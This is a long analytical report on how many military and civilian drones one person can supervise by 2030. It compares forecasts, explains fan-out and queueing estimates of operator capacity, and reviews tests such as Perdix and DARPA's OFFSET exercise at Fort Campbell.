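# Drone swarm autonomy by 2030: how many drones one person can supervise, and the limits set by computation and reliability

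## What a drone swarm is, and what supervising one means

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed aircraft that share information and adjust to one another in flight, without a separate human command for each. Engineers took the idea from flocks of birds and colonies of ants, in which each animal follows simple local rules and the group behaves in an orderly way without a leader. Armed forces want swarms to watch large areas, carry supplies and attack from several directions at once, and rescue services could use them to look for missing people. In all these uses, a person supervises many aircraft instead of flying one. The number one person can supervise depends on how much of the flying, searching and deciding software can take over, and on how much attention the remaining work needs.

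### Four meanings of the word

Experts have no agreed definition of a drone swarm. *Swarm Robotics*, a study by Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, uses the working definition of a system of robots that coordinate their actions to reach a common goal. The study reports that experts also disagree on the minimum size, with some accepting two robots and others wanting at least 40. People use the word "swarm" for at least four arrangements, and only the last clearly fits the study's definition.

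Light shows are the most familiar use of large groups of drones. Hundreds or thousands of drones draw pictures in the night sky, each following a path programmed in advance. Intel flew 1,218 drones for the 2018 Winter Olympics, a record at the time, and an external computer commanded them all. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli put the group's decision-making autonomy at "zero percent".

A salvo is a group of drones launched at about the same time, each on its own route. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* (2026), a commentary by Robert Tollast of the London defence think tank RUSI, calls Operation Spiderweb, in which Ukraine struck Russian bombers in 2025 with 117 partially autonomous drones, "swarm-like". The term fairly describes what the defenders faced, but the commentary doesn't describe the drones coordinating with one another. Tollast also mentions evidence that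 Russian salvos of hundreds of drones are less efficient than smaller ones because they lack software that plans the whole salvo together.

With such software, one person can direct several drones whether or not the drones coordinate among themselves. RUSI considers "single-operator, multi-platform operation" the best name for what current technology does. Ukrainian supply flights are an example. The operator marks a zone on a map, and the software plots routes for all the drones so that they do not collide, according to *Ціла група дронів одночасно* (2026) ("A whole group of drones at once"), a report by the news site Texty on an announcement from Ukraine's defence ministry. One screen shows the whole group. By the ministry's figures, one battalion doubled the cargo it delivered within a month of adopting the system.

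The fourth arrangement is the swarm, a group of drones that coordinates itself. *Drone Swarms Go to War*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes Ukrainian squads using software from the company Swarmer that determines which drone attacks first and when. The article calls such swarms "a battlefield staple", but RUSI finds that nobody has used swarms on a meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields. Part of this disagreement is over what counts as a swarm. Tollast uses the word only for groups that react together to new situations, which takes much more than agreeing on an order of attack. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi, has a still stricter definition. It expects a swarm to organise itself through exchanges between neighbouring drones, with no single point of failure, and concludes that most groups called swarms do not meet this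 standard.

It is rarely possible to tell from video which of the four a flight is. A better test is to remove one drone, or let one find something, and see whether the others change what they do. The distinction also matters for any claim that one person "controls" a thousand drones. The operator of a light show has a thousand aircraft in the air but almost no decisions to make about them, so the show is very little evidence of how many drones the same person could supervise in a search or in combat.

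### Central and decentralised control

Suppose forty volunteers are searching a valley for a missing hiker. A coordinator with a map and a radio could hear from each volunteer which patch they have covered and send them to the next. The coordinator then has all the information, so nobody searches the same gully twice. But a volunteer who loses radio contact behind a ridge gets no more instructions, and with four hundred volunteers the coordinator could not keep up with the calls.

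Alternatively, the volunteers could agree on a few rules before they set out: spread across the valley, keep the person on either side in sight, close the gap if somebody drops out, and shout if you find something. The search can continue if any one volunteer drops out, and it works about as well with four hundred people as with forty. But nobody has a picture of the whole search, so a gap can open without anyone noticing, and the organiser cannot say in advance who will be where.

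Drone groups can likewise be controlled centrally or in a decentralised way. Under central control, one computer, on the ground or aboard one of the drones, gives every drone its task. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli compare this to air traffic control. Under decentralised control, each drone runs its own copy of the program and uses data from its own sensors and messages from its neighbours. Designers also reduce the weaknesses of each approach. A centrally controlled group can be programmed so that, if the controlling drone fails, the one with the lowest tail number or the greatest altitude takes over. Orders can also go through several "squad leaders", which makes the group less vulnerable to broken radio links, though orders take longer to get through as the squads grow.

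Decentralised groups differ mainly in what the person sends them. The person can broadcast a single command to the whole group and let each drone work out its part. This works well under uncertainty, but the drones' specific actions are hard to predict. Alternatively, the person can choose from a library of ready-made behaviours stored on each drone. This makes the drones more predictable, except in situations the library doesn't cover.

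"Decentralised" describes how the drones coordinate with each other. A person is still in charge and chooses where they operate. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no general method for explaining how the rules inside each robot produce the behaviour of the group, so a supervisor can know every rule and still not know what forty drones will do.

### One drone, one mission

A search drone and an armed drone go through much the same steps, and the split between person and software is different at each.

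Most of the work before take-off is manual. *Live-Fly, Large-Scale Field Experimentation for Large Numbers of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (Chung, Clement and colleagues, 2016) describes how a team at the US Naval Postgraduate School flew 50 small winged drones (UAVs, or unmanned aerial vehicles) together. Technicians fitted batteries and cameras, tested control surfaces and radio links, and loaded the mission. At 20 minutes per aircraft, preparing 50 drones one after another would have taken more than sixteen hours. The team cut the checks to under ten minutes per drone and ran three stations in parallel, but still set aside nearly four hours. A crew then launched the drones one at a time, every 33.5 seconds on average, and they climbed automatically.

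Software took over navigation first and most completely. An autopilot steers the drone towards a waypoint, which is a latitude, a longitude and an altitude. In the Californian drones described by Chung and colleagues, a second computer, about as powerful as a smartphone, chose the waypoints and moved them for the autopilot to follow. The person supplies a destination or an area. The Ukrainian supply drones find their way to their destination without GPS.

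For a search, a person marks out the area, and software can divide it among the drones, then divide it again when something changes. InternetUA's *ШІ вперше керував бойовими дронами у системі рою* (2026) ("AI controlled combat drones in a swarm for the first time") reports the American company Shield AI's claim that it did this kind of re-planning in a test in Oklahoma. By the company's account, staff loaded only a general plan before take-off, and in flight the software recalculated routes and reassigned targets between two very different types of drone.

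Recognition is much less reliable. Software learns to recognise an object from examples, and the British Army's *Strength in swarms* says it needs thousands of images to do this reliably. Even then, it can fail when the scene changes. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian translation of a report by the journalist Katrina Manson, describes a Pentagon trial in June 2026 in which drones had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. Software on some of the drones proposed attacking white Chevrolet pickups parked outside the permitted area. A defence official thought this was because the software had earlier been trained with white Toyota pickups in a desert.

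The commanders in that trial still made the decision, and they refused the targets. Lorenz Meier, who runs the drone-software company Auterion, told Manson that for now a human commander always checks a target the software has found, although the technology can already run the whole sequence without one. The pickups are a good reason to keep that human check.

Either the software or the operator can control the last stage of a flight. When Auterion demonstrated its system on a farm in Maryland, the operator picked five patches on a camera image of an old tank and pressed one button. Five drones, loaded with chalk in place of explosive, flew the last 200 metres by themselves. On the Ukrainian supply flights, software flies the route, and the operator can take manual control only in the final stage.

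To bring the drones back, the Californian team could send a landing command to one drone or a whole group. The drones flew to a holding area, queued and landed automatically. A recovery crew then collected and inspected them. When one aircraft behaved oddly in flight, the team pulled it out of the formation and landed it manually.

A drone can be autonomous in some functions and not in others. It can land without help, search with some human help, and need a person to choose its target. Calling it "autonomous" without naming the function doesn't tell the reader which tasks still need a person, and those tasks create the supervisor's workload.

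### In the loop, on the loop, and over the mission

Specialists describe the person's role in terms of a control loop. Suppose a drone searching for the missing hiker spots a warm shape under some trees and has a blanket to drop. With a human in the loop, the drone sends a picture and drops the blanket only if somebody approves. With a human on the loop, the drone signals that it is about to drop the blanket and goes ahead unless somebody stops it in time. If the radio link fails, the first drone can't get approval, so the hiker goes without a blanket. The second drops it anyway, though the shape may be an animal.

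Not everyone uses the terms this way. The defence official in Manson's report described the commanders in the Pentagon trials as "on" the loop because the drones could find and attack a target autonomously, but added that a commander confirms the choice of target. Under the usual definition, a system that waits for confirmation has a person "in" the loop. People officially described as "on the loop" may therefore have more or less control than the phrase suggests, depending on what the system does when nobody responds.

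In mission-level supervision, the supervisor sets the goal, the area, the time and the limits. For example, the drones might be told to search a valley until dark, stay away from the power line, and drop a blanket to anyone they find. The supervisor then watches progress and can change the plan or call the drones home, but does not approve each action and may not know about a drop before it happens.

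When the US Air Force began testing Perdix, a small drone that flies in groups, military planners asked for a flight plan for each drone, as they would for any other aircraft. No such plan could exist, because the drones worked out their own paths in flight. The planners had to move from "you need a flight plan" to "you need a box", a phrase that Ekelhof and Persi Paoli cite. The box limits where and for how long the drones may fly, and the drones decide the rest.

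Telling the drones what to do inside the box is harder. In 2020 a group of robots could go to an area, look for red things and form a boundary around them, if programmers had first defined "red thing" and "boundary". The robots could not carry out an order like "take that hill". Research projects such as OFFSET, run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, were working on orders that fell between these two.

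### From five drones to a hundred

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) was flying a small group of drones by 2006. MIT News' *MIT's intelligent aircraft fly, cooperate autonomously* describes one operator with no piloting skill running three to five quadrotors, four-rotor helicopters a little smaller than a seagull. Software flew them from take-off to landing, and they could recharge at an automatic dock. This showed that a handful of drones could fly without pilots, but only in a laboratory, because they relied on an indoor positioning system and a PC for each aircraft. In August 2015 the Naval Postgraduate School kept 50 drones aloft together outdoors for 9 minutes and 45 seconds, after preparing 68 and launching 51. The trade site UAS Vision quoted a project lead who claimed a record for drones "under single operator control", but the U.S. Navy's *ARSENL Reaches Its Ultimate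 Goal of 50 Autonomous UAVs in Flight* (2015) describes two operators. According to Chung and colleagues, a "swarm operator" commanded the group's behaviour while a "swarm monitor" watched the health of the aircraft. Fatigue and overload had limited the team to five or six drones when it used conventional screens, and the flight showed that dividing the work by function could raise that limit. The drones themselves did little beyond following a leader, and radio contact was weak between the two groups of 25.

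In October 2016 three F/A-18 fighters released 103 Perdix drones over China Lake, California. The Department of Defense announced the test the following January and credited the drones with collective decision-making and "self-healing", meaning that the group adapts when members join or leave. William Roper, whose office ran the project, said that the drones were "not pre-programmed synchronized individuals" and had no leader, which would make them a swarm in the strict sense, unlike the light shows. He also said that humans would always be in the loop. The announcement reports that the drones withstood ejection at Mach 0.6 and minus 10 degrees Celsius, but it includes no measurements of the swarm behaviour and omits the number of people who supervised the flight.

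## What has been forecast for 2030, and how earlier forecasts fared

Ten years after the Perdix flight, officials and company heads talk about hundreds or thousands of drones under one person's command. Their statements are hard to compare because some are about a test flight and others about a purchase or the everyday conduct of a war. Many also have no deadline, so nobody can tell at the end of 2030 whether they came true.

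### Four claims in one sentence

"By 2030, one person will command a hundred drones" can mean at least four things.

A forecast for 2030 can mean that somebody will demonstrate the capability by then. A demonstration needs one successful flight, on a day and at a site the team has chosen, with engineers standing by. The Perdix flight and Auterion's attack on an old tank in Maryland were both demonstrations.

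It can mean that armed forces will own such a swarm. They will have paid for the drones and software, trained the crews, and be able to launch without the manufacturer's help. A brigade with two thousand drones that each need a pilot would not count, because those drones are not a swarm.

It can mean routine use, with ordinary units flying large groups of drones week after week, even in bad weather and under jamming.

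Or it can mean that the drones will attack without a person approving each use of force against a target. This depends at least as much on the law and on commanders' willingness to allow it as on the technology, which Auterion's head already considers ready.

Forecasts about swarm size and forecasts about attacks without human approval can come true independently. A government could let five drones attack without approval next month, or it could own a swarm of a thousand and still require a person to approve every target.

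Statements about Ukraine often mix these claims. In *NATO Drones*, a commentary for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, Fink and Westlake (2026) argue that Ukraine already uses swarm systems and that NATO must follow quickly. They describe one operator who supervises several drones, confirms the target and decides whether to attack. That is routine use with a human in the loop, and it lends little support to a forecast of a hundred drones per operator, or of drones that attack without approval. Fink and Westlake, who write as developers of such systems, credit software from the company Swarmer with more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, but that count doesn't show how many drones flew on each mission.

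### Current forecasts and targets

The European demonstrations with published numbers are fairly small. In January 2025 Sweden presented a swarm meant to work with ground troops, with a film showing ten quadcopters sending back video, as Gosselin-Malo reported in *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops* (2025). British companies built a swarm of eight drones in four months and tested it in Wales, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine helps UK build hunter-killer drone swarm* (2026). Two drones scouted ahead, the rest tracked targets, and a person approved strikes. The French company Thales has begun flight trials of a system that lets one operator control a group of drones, according to Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials*.

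Larger figures appear in Karpenko's *Рои автономных дронов с ИИ способны в ближайшее время стать массовым оружием* (2026) ("Swarms of autonomous AI drones could soon become a mass weapon"), a summary on the Russian state news site Vesti of an August 2026 report in The Times. According to this summary, at least six European companies have tested systems in which one person controlled 18 drones at once, American contractors have shown autonomous networks of more than 100 drones, and the Pentagon is working on a "swarm of swarms" of up to 500. The summary states how many people controlled the drones only for the European tests, so the figures of 18 and 100 may not be comparable. It also gives no year for the 500-drone swarm.

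Company heads go much further. In the same account, Marcel "Otto" Yon of the German company Autonomous Teaming expects the next stage to be formations of thousands on land, in the air and at sea. He also speaks, conditionally, of 10,000 drones acting fully autonomously. Ark Robotics is developing software that could let one operator control thousands of drones and ground robots from different makers, according to Briefly's *Robotics industry insider says the future is one soldier backed by AI*. Both companies are developing the technology they describe, and a product goal is weaker evidence than a forecast from someone with no commercial interest in it.

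Governments are vaguer about numbers. The UK's Defence Investment Plan, as quoted by RUSI, promises to "deliver operational impact through AI-enabled swarms", a phrase that doesn't specify how many drones. At a British demonstration attended by the defence publisher Janes, the company Applied Intuition UK described the goal as moving from one controller per drone to "one to many", which is no more exact.

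In January 2026 the Pentagon offered companies up to $100 million for an orchestrator, software that turns a person's stated intent into tasks for many vehicles. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, whose Defense Autonomous Warfare Group runs the contest with two partners, wants troops to command machines in plain language, as they already command people. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* reports this goal but doesn't give a number of drones. In November the Pentagon announced software for one operator to control a mixed group of uncrewed systems, according to *Pentagon Announces Development of Software to Control Drone Swarms* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

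Think tanks mostly forecast what drones will do to warfare. In *The Art of Swarming*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Jensen (2026) argues that swarms can make attack possible again where cheap sensors and long-range weapons have made it deadly to mass troops, provided that forces have a clear idea of how to use the swarms. In *Countering the Swarm*, a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Pettyjohn and Campbell (2026) think it likely that American forces will face an unavoidable drone threat in any future conflict, which could happen even if every drone needed its own pilot.

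The table sets out the current goals and expectations. A dash means that no deadline is known.

| Date | Who | Number of drones | Person's role | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | UK, Defence Investment Plan | open | open | — |
| January 2026 | Pentagon, orchestrator contest | open | gives orders in plain language | — |
| August 2026 (press report) | Pentagon, "swarm of swarms" | up to 500 | open | — |
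| August 2026 (press report) | Marcel Yon, Autonomous Teaming | thousands, perhaps 10,000 | none in the 10,000-drone case | — |
| November 2026 | Pentagon, software for mixed groups | open | one operator | — |
| Undated | Ark Robotics | thousands, with ground robots | one operator, intervening little | — |

None of the six combines a number of drones, a role for the person and a date. The common expectation of "hundreds of drones per person by 2030" is therefore mostly an inference from current trends. Some of the more dramatic images have even less basis. Tollast, writing for RUSI, points out that visions of Chinese drone clouds over Taiwan sometimes derive from light shows.

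### Reasons to expect fast progress

Armed forces have more drones than people to fly them, and an industry insider quoted by Briefly says drone manufacturing can be scaled up much more than the number of pilots. Ukraine sent more than a million drones to its front-line units in a single year, according to Defense One. RUSI estimates that Ukraine trained 5,000 people last year. Even the smallest drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it unless it follows a pre-programmed path, according to *Stronger together* (2026), an article on autonomous swarms.

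This argument is good but has two gaps. Many attack drones fly only once, so an operator can use up hundreds of them in a year without supervising two at once. And software that replaces pilots doesn't replace the rest of the crew. RUSI lists drivers, engineers and specialists in communications, electronic warfare and bomb assembly supporting each operator. Forces can also respond by training more people. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, announced in July 2026 that the alliance would train five times as many drone operators by 2027, according to UNN's *НАТО увеличит подготовку операторов дронов в пять раз к 2027 году* ("NATO will increase drone operator training fivefold by 2027").

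Jamming may be a stronger reason to adopt autonomy than the shortage of people. A pilot who steers by video needs an unbroken radio link, unlike a supervisor who has already set a mission. An army that loses many drones to jamming therefore has a reason to buy autonomy even for single aircraft, and much of that software can also be used for groups. RUSI considers it technically easy to make a salvo change its route or return when it meets jamming. But losing the link also stops the supervisor from correcting mistakes. Fink and Westlake warn that once communications fail, there may be little chance to correct poor intelligence, and that autonomy can then speed up the consequences.

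According to RUSI, a lack of onboard computing power was the main constraint until 2015, when the chip company Nvidia released its TX1, a small computer on a single chip. Nvidia's latest equivalents process almost ten times as much data. Such chips, cameras and laser rangefinders have also fallen so far in price that armies can afford to use them once. These improvements matter most for decentralised swarms, which need a computer in every drone.

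More than 230 defence companies have started up since 2022, many of them working on drones and the software that runs them, according to RUSI's *Swarming Software’s Defence Industrial Implications*.

Progress in AI is harder to quantify, but expectations have clearly changed. In 2020, robots still couldn't carry out an order like "take that hill". Less than six years later, the Pentagon was offering a prize for software that accepts orders in ordinary language and passes them to machines from different makers. The prize suggests that officials think such software is within reach, though it doesn't prove that the software works. The British group of eight is another sign of fast progress, since four months is a very short time for a military project.

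### Reasons to expect delay

Tollast writes in a commentary for RUSI that one person can control 100 drones today, but a Ukrainian specialist told him that drones that respond together to new situations remain "the holy grail".

Sources disagree about how far drone swarming has advanced. According to a commentary in the defence magazine War on the Rocks, there is "no evidence of true drone swarming, anywhere". It excludes light shows, groups that follow a leader (as the 50 drones of 2015 did), and a hundred drones under one operator. *Race to build drone swarms could decide Ukraine, says Petraeus*, a press article, reports that CSIS described swarming as being at the stage of "small-scale experiments". It also cites a Ukrainian defence source who considered large AI swarms not currently achievable. The Cipher Brief, a security news site, however, placed armed AI swarms in "the advanced stages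 of testing".

These descriptions conflict less than they seem to. A test with eight drones can be both advanced and small in scale. One person may also be directing a hundred drones through a good planning program, even if no group of drones yet counts as a true swarm. The sceptics have a strong case against collective intelligence by 2030, but their argument gives hardly any reason to doubt that one person could supervise many drones.

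BAE Systems' *Stop operating drones. Start commanding swarms* (2026) gives a more practical reason for doubt. The British arms company is working on swarm control, yet it describes swarms as "a long way from being deployed in reality". It attributes the delay to the operator, who may face too many decisions or not trust the drones to stay within their orders. BAE gains from presenting this as an unsolved problem because it offers a solution, but the admission is still unusual, since sellers tend to describe their products as nearly ready.

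Civilian research supports the worry about overload. Researchers at NASA's Langley centre flew five drones at once through simple departures, loops and arrivals, with each supervisor watching only one aircraft, and then simulated supervising several at a time. Aerospace America, the magazine of an American engineering society, reports that operators consistently said they could not monitor several vehicles at once unless automation took over the routine work. This is the operators' opinion, not a measured limit. It is also an argument for more automation, which those who expect rapid progress assume is coming.

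Procurement may take longer than development. RUSI finds that developers of swarm software are still waiting for larger orders across Europe, and that British officials hesitate to buy drones at all because they fear the drones will soon be obsolete. Fink and Westlake describe a related problem in allied armies, which own advanced drones but have not consistently written coordinated autonomy into their doctrine, procurement and training. Ukrainian units have developed rules for when information is reliable enough to fly on, but many apply only to one unit or one type of mission. Turning them into alliance-wide standards takes years of committee work and exercises.

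### The 2007 limit of five vehicles

Enthusiasts can point to a prediction that looks foolish today. RUSI's commentary cites an unnamed 2007 study that held that one person could reliably control no more than five vehicles, even with perfect autonomous systems. The likeliest source is work at MIT's Humans and Automation Laboratory. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) presents that work alongside the results of earlier experiments. The estimate itself comes from *Predicting operator capacity for supervisory control of multiple UAVs* (Cummings, Nehme and Crandall, 2007).

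In one study, people supervised armed drones in a simulated mission against air defences. The researchers then used a computer search to find the number of drones that minimised a combined measure of fuel use, missed targets and delays caused by the operator handling problems slowly or in a poor order. The best number was two to four, and performance fell significantly beyond about five.

The 2007 paper uses the words "theoretically perfect" to describe the human operator, an important detail that RUSI's summary changes. One curve shows what a flawless operator could achieve, and a second allows for slow decisions, misunderstandings and overload. The autonomy the paper assumes is far from perfect. In the simulation behind the figure of five, software flew the aircraft, helped with navigation and suggested actions, but the operator still had many decisions to make for each drone.

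In the same paper, Cummings and colleagues reported higher numbers from eight simulated drone and missile experiments, comparing the largest group that one operator had handled in each. One person managed a single drone when navigation and the mission were both manual, and two with an autopilot. With some help in navigation and software that proposed actions for approval, one person could manage four or five. The number rose to eight for search weapons that divided tasks among themselves, an ability that did not yet exist in service, and to twelve for cruise missiles that needed only high-level direction. They wrote that they were not claiming a fixed maximum for any level of automation. They expected the number to rise as software took over more of the work, which is roughly what happened.

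Such limits also assume that the drones work independently. In a companion experiment, Cummings and Mitchell (2008), *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, had twelve people, most with military or flying experience, each supervise four identical simulated drones. If one drone ran into trouble, no other drone took over its task, and the problem remained until the operator dealt with it.

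Earlier estimates of how many drones one person could supervise compared how long a drone could operate alone with how long the operator needed to help it, and assumed that help always arrived at once. When Cummings and Mitchell added the delays, the predicted number fell by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the software. Most of the delay came from operators not noticing that a drone needed help, which accounted for 63 per cent of the waiting in the easier sessions and 72 per cent in the harder ones. Even when the software acted by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds, the predicted number fell by 36 per cent. Only three people tried each version of the software, so the percentages are rough.

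If a swarm reassigned tasks by itself, the assumption that drones are independent would no longer hold, and many problems would never reach the person supervising it. That person would still have difficulty noticing the problems that did. A flight of a hundred drones doesn't by itself refute the estimate of five, because the two numbers are for different jobs. To overturn that estimate, a test would have to show that one person can supervise far more than five drones, with about as many decisions per drone, without performance falling.

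### OFFSET and Replicator

American programmes with numerical targets provide a second test. DARPA's OFFSET programme aimed for small infantry units to use swarms of up to 250 aircraft and ground robots in cities. Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* summarises the programme's study of a single human supervisor, which concerned a mix of 100 aircraft and ground robots. That is 40% of the target and 20 times the supposed limit of five.

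The US Navy's earlier efforts were more modest than their names suggested. Its SWARM event used about a dozen autonomous boats in very simple manoeuvres, according to Defense One, and LOCUST, an exercise with flying drones, relied on choreographed movements.

In August 2023, Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced that the Pentagon's Replicator programme would field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, or by August 2025 at the latest. The programme missed this purchasing target, though Defense One gives no figure for the shortfall. The article describes Donovan's group as essentially Replicator under a new name. It also reports that slow purchasing was a smaller problem than making thousands of drones useful to commanders who cannot spare a soldier for each. Even if Replicator had met its target, the Pentagon would still have lacked a general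 way for a few people to command the drones together, which is why its successor is now paying for an orchestrator.

Three cases are too few to establish a statistical rule, but they suggest how to read forecasts for 2030. Low limits on the number of drones per person have held only for the task and software that produced them, so neither five nor 18 is evidence of a natural ceiling. Demonstrations have fallen short of their targets, but only by a factor of two or three. Purchasing has fallen behind schedule despite a senior official's public commitment and a two-year deadline. A force that wants to own a large swarm by the end of 2030 will therefore probably have to place its main orders by 2028. The three cases do not show whether governments will stop requiring human approval for each engagement, because none of the programmes set a date for that.

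### The four claims on 31 December 2030

A forecast can be scored only if people agree beforehand on what counts. In the wordings below, a "large swarm" is a group of drones flying outdoors at the same time under one person's supervision. If one drone drops out or finds something, the others must adjust without a new command for each. Technicians may prepare and recover the aircraft, but only the supervisor may direct them in flight.

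Each claim is worth scoring at two swarm sizes, 25 drones and 100. Twenty-five is just above the 18 drones in the European tests, and RUSI considers 100 possible today for a single operator, though without the collective behaviour.

1. Demonstration: by 31 December 2030, at least one large swarm has flown for 30 minutes or more, and a government or an independent observer has published the number of drones, the number of people and how often the supervisor had to step in.
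2. Ownership: by 31 December 2030, the armed forces of at least one country have accepted delivery of a large swarm with its software, and have declared a unit made up of their own personnel ready to use it.
3. Routine use: during 2030, at least three units of one country's armed forces have each flown a large swarm on 50 or more operational missions without the manufacturer's staff at the controls. Surveillance and supply missions count, and exercises do not.
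4. Action without approval of each engagement: by 31 December 2030, a government has confirmed, or a United Nations inquiry has established, that a large swarm carried out two or more attacks in one mission without a person approving each target. A chance to veto is not approval. A target that a person picked individually before or during the flight counts as approved, and attacks on other uncrewed aircraft do not count.

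A manufacturer's press release or video is not enough for any of the four. The approval requirement will be the hardest to verify, because a government that has given its drones this freedom may have good reasons to deny it. If credible reports exist but nobody has confirmed them by the deadline, the fair score is "unresolved".

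## How many drones one person can supervise

One person can supervise many drones only if each needs little attention. George Mason University's *The new art of herding robots* (2026) describes a team that wants one or two people to run hundreds of cheap robots as a defence against hostile drones. A formula that researchers have had for more than twenty years gives a useful first estimate of how many drones one person can supervise, but the estimate is usually too high.

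### The fan-out formula

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can supervise at an acceptable level of performance. It depends on two durations. Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long each spell of attention takes. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derived fan-out from the share of a person's time that one robot takes up. Suppose a search drone works alone for 5 minutes and then needs 30 seconds of help. It takes up 30 seconds in every 330, or one eleventh of the person's time, so the person has time for eleven such drones. In general:

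fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

The "plus one" is the drone that the person is helping while the other ten fly alone.

Doubling the neglect time to 10 minutes raises the result to 21, and so does halving the interaction time to 15 seconds. In practice the two durations affect each other. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes its instructions in formal logic. It might work alone for a long time, but writing the instructions could take so long that the person gains nothing. Slowing a robot down also lengthens its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but a slower search drone is rarely an improvement. A fan-out figure therefore means little unless it is reported with the level of performance the robots had to maintain.

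The person spends most of the interaction time thinking. They have to choose which robot to help, work out what is happening to it, plan a solution and turn the plan into commands. Olsen and Goodrich suspected that the second step, catching up on a robot's situation, does most to limit how many robots one person can control, however capable the robots are. Software can help with the choice, but only if it can identify which robot needs help most. Olsen and Goodrich compare this to a guard watching security cameras. If the screen shows each camera in turn, the guard may miss a fast intruder. If it shows whichever camera detects the most movement, the guard will see waving trees on a windy night.

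One person can supervise more drones by giving a single order to many of them at once. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), an account of a swarm system for DARPA's OFFSET programme, reports that in earlier work one operator could command eight to twelve robots. It explains that the operator's effort grows in proportion to the number of robots when they work independently, but a shared command spreads the interaction time over the whole group. If one 60-second order sends 20 drones to search a valley, it takes 3 seconds of the operator's time per drone. With the same neglect time of 5 minutes, the formula now gives 101 drones instead of 11. This works as long as all 20 drones need the same next order. If one gets stuck behind a ridge, the supervisor has to deal with it individually.

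### Queues and unnoticed problems

The formula leaves out the delays that Cummings and Mitchell found so costly. A person can solve only one difficult problem at a time, so when two drones need help at once, one of them waits. Their version adds the waiting time to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If the drones in the first example wait a minute on average, their number falls from 11 to just over 4.

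In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, an interaction with a drone lasted 82 seconds on average. A drone in the queue waited 35 seconds, but one whose problem the operator had not noticed waited 264 seconds. Faster controls shorten the interaction and the queue, but they don't help the operator notice a problem, such as a drone that has flown into a danger area or keeps circling over a finished task.

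Switching from one drone to another also takes time, since the operator must leave one problem and understand the next. Cummings and Mitchell could not measure this time separately because their software recorded where the operator clicked, which doesn't show when the operator had understood the situation. The switching time is included in the 82 seconds, but we can't determine from this experiment how much of it better displays could remove.

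### The person as a server

Queueing theory offers another way to estimate this limit. It treats the supervisor as a "server" who handles requests one at a time, like a clerk at a counter, and is used to calculate how much of the time the server is busy. If each drone needs help twice an hour, for 30 seconds each time, it takes up one minute of the supervisor's hour, so 42 drones take up 42 minutes, or 70%. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time.

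For the same drones, the fan-out formula gives 60 because it assumes the supervisor is busy every minute of the hour. A real supervisor needs some spare time because requests don't arrive at even intervals. If they come at random from a large group of drones and each takes exactly 30 seconds, a standard formula gives an average wait of 35 seconds when the supervisor is busy 70% of the time, and 2 minutes and 15 seconds at 90%. A fairly small increase in the number of drones can therefore make waits much longer.

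The supervisor in this example can handle 84 requests an hour, however many drones send them. Ten drones would reach that limit if each asked for help about every seven minutes, and 200 drones would reach it if each asked about every 2.4 hours. The number of drones one person can supervise therefore depends mainly on how often each drone needs help, which fits the low 2007 estimate for drones that needed many decisions. This is why Adams, a robotics researcher at Oregon State University, can expect delivery companies to make one person responsible for very large numbers of drones.

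The weak point of the calculation is its assumption that drones get into trouble independently. If a loss of GPS stops all 42 drones at once, the last one waits more than 20 minutes for its 30 seconds of help, even though the supervisor's average workload over the day may be manageable. Such a wait is tolerable if the drones can hover safely or fly home by themselves. A person can therefore supervise more drones on a normal day than in an emergency, and the emergency number matters more for safety.

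### A hundred robots at Fort Campbell

The main field study comes from the final exercise of OFFSET, in November 2021. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer yes to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* They followed a team led by Raytheon BBN in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. Small off-the-shelf drones and ground robots, costing about $750 to $3,900 each, had to gather information from buildings, find an important target and secure it. Devices playing the enemy could "neutralise" a robot that came too close, which then had to stop its task until a "medic" revived it.

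The commander worked in a room with no view of the robots and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the town as a model on a table. The commander could turn, enlarge and move the model with two hand controllers. Pointing at a robot brought up its battery level, radio contact and current task. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors, because the images were poor and the robots often lost contact.

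Most commands were preset plays, such as watching a building from outside, cordoning off an area or exploring a house. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* compares the commander to a quarterback, who selects a play and makes small adjustments. The commander could pick a play and a building, and the software would choose nearby robots with the right equipment, which then planned their own routes. The team also wrote a mission plan in advance and tested it in simulation. The commander could start a whole phase of the plan, with many robots in several plays, with one signal. Popular Science's *An inside look at how one person can control a swarm* quotes Shane Clark, who led the work at Raytheon BBN, saying that the operator dealt with the robots "as a collective, not as individuals".

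Two commanders took turns. Both had joined the project in 2017 and helped develop the system, and they used the interface for three to eight hours a week. The study therefore shows what experts can do but offers little guidance on how soldiers would manage after a short course.

Figures like 100 are counts of all the robots that took part, which can be much higher than the number moving at any one moment. On 16 November one commander had 91 physical robots and sent out 74 of them within 35 minutes, many of them more than once. After the team added 30 simulated robots, the commander deployed 103 different robots. Popular Science credits a single operator with 130 physical and 30 simulated vehicles, but none of the shifts that Adams and colleagues list fits that description. Their largest group, with 140 physical and 50 simulated robots, had two commanders, each responsible for half of the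 team's area.

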